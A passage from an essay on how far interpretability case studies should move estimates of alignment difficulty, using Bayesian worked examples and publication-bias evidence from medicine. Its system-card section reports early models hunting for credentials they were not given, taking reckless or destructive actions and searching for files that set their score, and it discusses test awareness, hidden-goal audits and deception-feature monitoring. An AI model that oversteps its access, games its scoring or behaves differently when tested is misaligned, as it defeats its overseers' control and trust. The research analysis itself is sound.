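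They also changed the scoring rules. An earlier version had given too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to recognise it. They tuned the rules against 22 reports that two of the researchers had graded by hand, then finalised them before scoring all the runs. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools that produce evidence from inside the model.

The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the fictional paper. When it mentioned "known reward model biases", it may have been drawing on its own memory, as the verbalisers in the study by Li and colleagues did. This matters less for an audit, because the auditor was trying to find out what the model knew, and the copy's memory is also the model's. It matters more for a claim that the model was thinking about those biases when it added chocolate to a recipe.

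The game also shows why a clean result is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal of this kind. An auditor that finds such goals 14% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, reports nothing. The chance of a hidden goal falls only to:

(0.10 × 0.86) / (0.10 × 0.86 + 0.90) = 8.7%

Searching the training data can be much more effective. When the auditor could search only the data from the first stage of training, it often found the fictional paper almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no benefit. A real model's misalignment may not come from documents that are so easy to find.

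### A risk feature that worked in both directions

Anthropic now uses these tools on models before release. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic offered only to selected partners, describes several cases in which early versions went too far in pursuing a user's goal. In one, the model had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials to sign it, so it began searching the system for credentials that nobody had given it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search.

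A reader might expect suppressing the feature to make the model safer if they took the label to mean a cause, or less safe if they took it to mean a warning. A summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten reports the second outcome, saying that blocking such features made the model "even more aggressive" because it could no longer recognise the risk.

That isn't what Anthropic found in this case. Both changes to the feature reduced the search for credentials:

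| Change to the feature | Search for credentials | What the model did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Less common | Worked on the task by ordinary means |
| Strongly amplified | Less common | Called the task unsafe and refused |

In some other settings, moderately amplifying a feature of this kind made the bad action more likely, while stronger amplification led the model to refuse. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden action and its badness, so they make the action more salient at low strength and trigger a refusal at high strength. This explanation fits the results, but Anthropic came up with it after seeing them.

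The label described reasonably well when the feature was active, but it wasn't enough to predict the effect of changing the feature. Testing only one direction or one strength would also have been misleading. Emotion vectors had similarly surprising effects. Adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions, apparently because it deliberated less, while adding vectors for frustration and paranoia made it more careful.

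Even an effect with the expected sign may have little to do with the label. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The sentence made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that answer, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. He looked for a direction that carried the expert's choice into the explanation. In the strongest case, the direction predicted the choice almost perfectly, and changing it had a larger effect than changing a random direction of similar geometry.

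He then fitted another direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels, so that it couldn't represent the expert's choice. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the original effect was therefore not specific to the expert's choice, and the comparison with a random direction had not shown this. Case studies of deception features also need a comparison with a direction fitted to scrambled labels.

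### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic also used features to monitor Mythos Preview's training. It chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, flagged transcripts on which they were unusually active, and had people review the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for the files that would determine its score. Features don't have to be nearly as accurate for monitoring as for explaining behaviour, because a person reads the transcript before deciding what happened. But reviewing flagged transcripts can't show how many problems the features missed.

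Anthropic measured test awareness in Mythos Preview with a verbaliser and a probe. The verbaliser detected some awareness, most of it unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, compared with about 0.3% of turns in internal coding sessions. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Anthropic reasonably had more confidence in transcripts that both flagged, but the weak agreement means that at least one of the methods measures awareness poorly.

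Researchers then tested whether the awareness affected behaviour by suppressing directions related to being tested, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly because the model helped with more harmful requests. Deception and power-seeking changed little. Control directions, taken from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving, had smaller effects or none. This experiment is more informative about alignment than the 7.6% figure because it estimates how much the test results might depend on the model recognising a test.

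Anthropic did not run such an experiment for another finding. In two training transcripts, the verbaliser produced text about how a grader would judge the model's work, although the model had written nothing about grading. Sparse autoencoder features gave no specific sign of such reasoning. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbaliser because the references appeared at many tokens, and suggested that the autoencoder might be too small to have learned the relevant feature. Anthropic may be right, but a disagreement between two imperfect tools should lower confidence in both, and nobody tested whether the supposed reasoning changed what the model did.

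Later system cards rely on similar evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions and that its internal activity indicated it was aware they were transgressive. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. The company changed its overall assessment because of what the models had done, rather than anything researchers had found inside them.

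For Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 for test awareness meant that the internal evidence connected the awareness to a specific choice by the model. 43% of transcripts scored that high, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, because that was a percentage of individual turns and didn't require a connection to any choice.

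In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the new system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a model that recognises a test might behave better, worse or the same. Repeating the suppression experiment on Mythos 5.2 would help, but it might understate the effect because, as Astral Codex Ten points out about the earlier version, nobody knows how much of the model's awareness the suppression removed.

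## Work out how far to move the estimate

After applying the earlier checks to a case study, a reader still has to decide how much to change her estimate of how difficult alignment is. A rough calculation helps, mainly by showing which of her doubts affect that estimate. The probabilities in it are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is easy, and she counts every other possibility as hard. Let L be the hypothesis that models are broadly legible, so that people can usually state and check how they work. She needs four more numbers:

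| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Chance that L is true if alignment is easy | 60% |
| Chance that L is true if alignment is hard | 40% |
| Chance of explaining a random prompt if L is true | 40% |
| Chance of explaining a random prompt if L is false | 10% |

### One success, reported in three ways

In the simplest case, researchers draw one prompt at random and their method explains it. The probability of this result is:

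if alignment is easy: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28

if alignment is hard: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22

The likelihood ratio is 0.28 / 0.22 = 1.27. Multiplying her prior odds of 3 to 7 by 1.27 gives a 35.3% chance that alignment is easy.

Now suppose the researchers tried 20 random prompts and published one that worked, without mentioning the others. She learns only that at least one try succeeded. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰:

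if L is true: 1 − 0.6²⁰ = 0.99996

if L is false: 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.878

Weighting these by the chances of L gives 0.951 if alignment is easy and 0.927 if it is hard. The ratio is 1.03, so her estimate rises to just 30.5%. The rise is small because researchers with 20 tries would probably have found something to publish even if models were mostly illegible.

If the researchers instead report that exactly five of the 20 prompts worked, she can use the binomial formula. There are 15,504 ways to choose which five succeed, so the probability is 15,504 × p⁵ × (1 − p)¹⁵. That comes to 0.0746 if L is true and 0.0319 if L is false. The ratio for alignment is 1.17, and her estimate becomes 33.5%.

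Five successes in 20 is close to the informal hit rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and with these inputs it is only mildly good news. Four in 20 would have lowered her estimate to 26.4%. One success makes such a difference because the calculation allows only two success rates, 40% and 10%, and 25% fits neither very well. With 50 successes in 200, the same formula would make her almost certain of L, and that certainty would be unjustified. A more careful version would assign probabilities to many possible rates.

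### The limit set by the link to alignment

If she became certain that L is true, the likelihood ratio would be 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and her estimate would be 39.1%. No number of successful case studies can raise it above that. If she became certain that L is false, her estimate would fall to 22.2%.

The range is narrow because she thinks legibility and easy alignment are only loosely connected. Researchers might clearly identify a bad goal but have no reliable way to remove it, or a model nobody understands might behave well anyway. Someone who disagrees can change the first two inputs. The table shows the result if L has a 90% chance of being true when alignment is easy and a 30% chance when it is hard. The last column keeps the original link but adds a chance that a finding is an artefact.

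| Report | Original inputs | Stronger link | Some successes are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt explained | 35.3% | 45.5% | 33.6% |
| At least one success in 20 tries | 30.5% | 31.6% | 30.1% |
| Five successes in 20 tries | 33.5% | 40.3% | 24.6% |
| Certainty that L is true | 39.1% | 56.3% | 39.1% |

A stronger link between legibility and alignment greatly increases the largest possible shift in the estimate, but it barely changes the shift that a hand-picked success justifies. So people who disagree about whether legibility matters for alignment should still agree that such an example is weak evidence.

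For the last column, I assume that whenever the method fails, there is a 10% chance that it produces a convincing but false explanation. Apparent success rates then rise to 46% if L is true and 19% if it is false. She should expect about nine apparent successes in 20 if L is true and about four if it is false, so five is now evidence against L. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the method finds an explanation where there is none, which tests on random networks can help to estimate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, the risk of a false one grows with the number and complexity of the candidate explanations.

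### Evidence that someone has filtered

The difference between one random prompt and the best of 20 is an example of a general problem. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates it with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. The two biases are equally likely at the start. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

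That depends on why she mentioned those flips. If she picked the three positions in advance, each head doubles the odds, giving 8 to 1, or 89%. If she reports every head and never mentions tails, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 2³ / 2⁷, or 1 to 16, which is about 6%. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* works out both figures and points out that listeners can be badly misled if they are wrong about the speaker's rule, but not if they know it.

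Readers of case studies often don't know the rule. Suppose our reader thinks the researchers were equally likely to have drawn one prompt or tried 20. She also assumes they would have published nothing if every try had failed. Researchers who try 20 prompts nearly always have a success to publish, while those who try one usually don't. A published success therefore makes it about 80% likely that they tried 20. Her estimate rises only to 31.5%, which is much closer to the 30.5% for 20 tries than to the 35.3% for one.

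Researchers can fix much of this by describing how they chose their examples. *Heads I Win, Tails?* concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", because readers can correct for it. Lindsey and colleagues made their selected examples much more informative by disclosing how often their method gave results they found satisfying.

Reading more papers is a less reliable remedy. If one group hides its failures, its results will look odd beside everyone else's. But if most groups publish what worked because journals and readers prefer it, their papers will all be biased in the same direction, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. This can happen even if the groups are honest about what they publish.

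The quality of the example is also informative. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests asking whether the evidence offered by someone arguing for a conclusion is stronger or weaker than expected. If a well-funded laboratory shows its best explanation and half the graph consists of error nodes, a reader who expected better should become more pessimistic.

### How much medicine leaves out

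Interpretability research has no complete record of attempted studies, so nobody can measure how much its literature omits. Medicine has such a record for some drugs, because companies seeking approval in the United States must report their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's records with journal articles. For four newer antidepressants, journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only seven of the 15 negative ones. Journals published both positive trials of one of the drugs, vilazodone, but none of its five negative trials. Across the four drugs, the average benefit over placebo was 0.29 standard deviations in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's records.

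Researchers who study animals have to estimate the missing results instead. In *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement*, Sena, van der Worp and colleagues (2010) concluded that published studies overstated the benefit of stroke treatments by about 30%. According to *Systematic reviews and meta-analysis of preclinical studies*, only 2% of the 525 publications reported no significant effect. A statistical method based on the lopsided pattern of results estimated that about 200 studies were missing, and adding estimated results for them reduced the average benefit from 30.1% to 23.3%.

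These corrections leave most of the effect in place, whereas in our calculation, hiding 19 tries removed nearly all of the update. Part of the difference is that the medical researchers averaged many studies, while our reader saw one. The effort each attempt takes probably matters too. A company can't easily run 20 large trials and publish the best, but a researcher can generate 20 attribution graphs in an afternoon. When researchers don't report their failures, I would discount a result more heavily if each attempt takes little effort.

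A finding can also fail to hold up when someone repeats the study. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) attempted to replicate positive results from 164 papers, and 49.3% of the papers held up by the usual statistical test. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The fields are too different to use the 49.3% replication rate as the chance that an interpretability finding is real. Interpretability researchers can rerun exactly the same network, which removes one source of failure, but they can also try many more analyses, which makes chance findings more likely.

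### When several studies count as one

Suppose five studies each explain one random prompt. All five bear on alignment through L, so the reader should first work out how likely five successes are if L is true and if L is false, and only then update her estimate for alignment. Five successes raise that estimate to 39.1% after rounding, just under the limit she would reach if she were certain of L. If she instead multiplied the five ratios of 1.27 together, she would get 3.34 and an estimate of 58.9%, which is above that limit.

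If all five studies examine the same model, they share another weakness, because that model may be unusually easy to read. Suppose each model has an 80% chance of being readable if L is true and a 20% chance if L is false. Proof that this one model is readable would then raise her estimate to 35.3%, and a hundred more studies of the same model could not raise it further. Equally good proof that a second, unrelated model is readable would raise it to 38.0%. Proof about a successor from the same developer, with similar training data, would raise it by less.

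The replication project faced the same question, because it tested several claims from some papers. A paper should count once if its claims are either all right or all wrong, but each claim should count separately if they are independent. The success rate was 55.1% counting by claim and 49.3% counting by paper. A case study that explains ten behaviours with one transcoder is somewhere in between, but a flaw in the transcoder could affect all ten explanations.

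This kind of dependence can be hard to notice when the numbers are large. Mahale compared 7,561 circuits for the John-and-Mary task, which makes more than 28 million pairs. Each circuit appears in thousands of those pairs, so he calculated his margins of error by resampling circuits rather than pairs. He also avoided significance tests across the settings, because he had designed the grid of settings rather than drawing them at random. His margins describe uncertainty only within that grid.

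### What biologists learned about small models

Researchers who study a small network to learn about a large one are in much the same position as biologists who study mice to learn about people. *Models and mechanisms* identifies two difficulties. The animal and the human differ in ways that affect the result, and researchers have to judge whether the animal is suitable while knowing little about the human mechanism. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, applies the philosopher Daniel Steel's work on this problem to language models. The circle is that researchers would not need the animal if they had to understand the target fully before they could check that the two are alike.

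One solution is comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the mechanism in the animal, then check the human only at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* argues that extrapolation becomes more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar. In interpretability, a few well-chosen interventions on the large model would therefore be more useful than studying the small one in more detail.

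Without such tests, results from a small model should change our reader's estimate only slightly. If small models have a 60% chance of being readable when L is true and a 40% chance when it is false, even proof that they are readable would raise her estimate to only 31.7%.

In medicine, how often animal results carry over to humans depends heavily on what counts as carrying over. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, followed treatments for at least ten years after the first animal study. Half reached a human study and 40% reached a randomised trial, but 5% were approved. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, looked at studies of injuries in small animals and found that 20% led to human trials. Of 83 drugs with enough clinical data to judge, three became the first of their kind approved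 for the injury researchers had tested them on in animals.

Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% concordance between positive results in animals and humans, but that figure is a ratio of success rates and doesn't measure how often the animal result correctly predicted the human one. Approval rates, on the other hand, can understate how well animal results carry over, because a drug can work and still fail because of side effects. Someone told that an interpretability result "carries over" should likewise ask whether the method was useful on a larger model or merely ran on it.

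### The same discount for bad news

If researchers pick one prompt at random and fail to explain it, our reader's estimate falls from 30% to 28.3%. The drop is smaller than the rise after a success, because she expected failure to be common whether L was true or not.

She learns almost nothing from a hand-picked failure. A method that explains 40% of prompts and one that explains 10% will both almost certainly fail on at least one of 20 prompts, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1.

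Suppose instead that a critic shows that a published explanation was false. If the prompt was a single random draw, the reader should now count it as a failure, which makes her estimate 28.3%. If it was the only apparent success in 20 tries, there were actually no successes, and her estimate falls to 22.2%. If the researchers had several other explanations that survive the same criticism, her estimate should hardly change. She needs to know how the prompt was selected to interpret the refutation, just as she did for the original claim.

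Critics sometimes find a flaw in a whole method. This is more serious than a flaw in one study because it makes a false success more likely in every study that used the method, so a reader should revisit all of them.

### The case for a lighter discount

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore findings one dislikes, since a fact is still evidence even when an advocate chose to mention it. People who already know the best arguments for their own side have especially little excuse, because selection hasn't hidden those arguments from them. Turner and colleagues, for example, found that journals exaggerated the benefit of antidepressants, but the drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's complete records.

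The problem also has little effect on existence proofs. Suppose our reader had thought that nobody could explain any prompt if L were false, so the 10% in the first table should be zero. One genuine explanation would then prove L and move her estimate to 39.1%, whether the researchers had tried one prompt or a thousand.

A case study is an existence proof only if its explanation is genuine. If one in ten failed attempts produces a convincing but false explanation, researchers who make 20 attempts have an 88% chance of finding at least one, even when no prompt can be explained. For an existence proof, careful interventions therefore matter much more than a hit rate. Most people who follow the field stopped believing some time ago that explanation was totally impossible, so another existence proof should change their estimates less.

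Improvement in the case studies over time is harder to dismiss, because selection can't explain it if laboratories pick their best example by the same rule every year. My calculation misses this because it treats legibility as fixed. Better tools might make next year's models easier to read than this year's, and Amodei's optimism depends on that possibility.

Counts of successes can be compared over time only if the number of attempts stays the same. If a method explains 1% of prompts, 20 tries have an 18% chance of producing at least one success, and 200 tries have an 87% chance. The number of published successes will therefore rise as more people join the field, even if the method never improves. A rising success rate on fresh random prompts would be good evidence of progress, much stronger than a growing list of circuits.

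Given these objections, a light discount is appropriate mainly for claims that a mechanism exists, and only if the interventions are sound. These claims seldom change estimates of alignment difficulty.

### Studies that would deserve a larger update

The simplest improvement is to draw prompts at random and report how many the method explained. With the original inputs, six successes in 20 would raise the reader's estimate to 37.8%, and two would lower it to 22.4%. Twenty prompts are enough to bring her estimate close to either limit, so a small random sample can be more informative than a long series of selected examples. Whether an explanation is satisfactory should be judged by people who didn't produce it.

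Registering predictions in advance limits a different kind of selection, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that worked. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals review and accept before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

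Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports. Registration also works less well when nobody checks it. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) examines experiments on psychic ability, a field where most scientists expect no real effects. Researchers found support for 16% of hypotheses in a closely supervised registry and 46.6% of unregistered ones. But the paper also describes an earlier comparison in psychology, using registries with little scrutiny, that found no significant difference. Even in the supervised registry, researchers had posted results for only 38 of 53 confirmatory studies.

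*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because expense no longer discourages people from searching until something works. This answers the objection that registering such experiments is pointless. Researchers can still explore as much as they like, as long as they label it as exploration. The argument applies equally well to work on circuits.

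*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep during training, is a good example of useful preregistration. The researchers publicly recorded every prediction and threshold before they saw the data, then reported which predictions passed, failed or couldn't be scored. They also named in advance seven results that would count as outright refutations, and two of them occurred. They reserved three more training runs for later tests and did not look at them. Readers can learn a lot from the paper's successes because it had a real chance of reporting failures and did report some.

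The predictions should distinguish the proposed explanation from its rivals. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that may rely on gender directly or use a person's profession as a proxy. Researchers can reproduce the evidence for either account, so to choose between them they need unfamiliar cases in which the two accounts predict different translations.

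When researchers plant mechanisms in a network, they can measure how often a method finds them and how often it reports one that isn't there. Most case studies lack both rates. However, a network forced to learn a particular algorithm may be easier to interpret than one trained normally, and researchers can't be sure what a normally trained network has learned. Auditing games avoid some of this problem by planting a goal and letting the network develop its own way of pursuing it. They also test something closer to alignment than rhyme or arithmetic, so a reader could reasonably use a stronger link, with a higher ceiling, for their results.

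Outsiders can catch problems that a careful reading would miss. *The Story is Not the Science* describes a replication of the John-and-Mary work whose report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, even though the circuit's measured performance was −4.2%. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* recommends that auditors look for tests on random or complete data, reports of negative cases, and checks that the method fails on networks where it should fail. It also mentions Second Look Research, a group that replicates interpretability and AI safety work and publishes its code.

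An outside test is most valuable when the outsiders choose the prompts and agree to publish whatever they find. Rerunning the original code on the original prompts can expose a bug or a misreported number, but it doesn't change which examples are tested.
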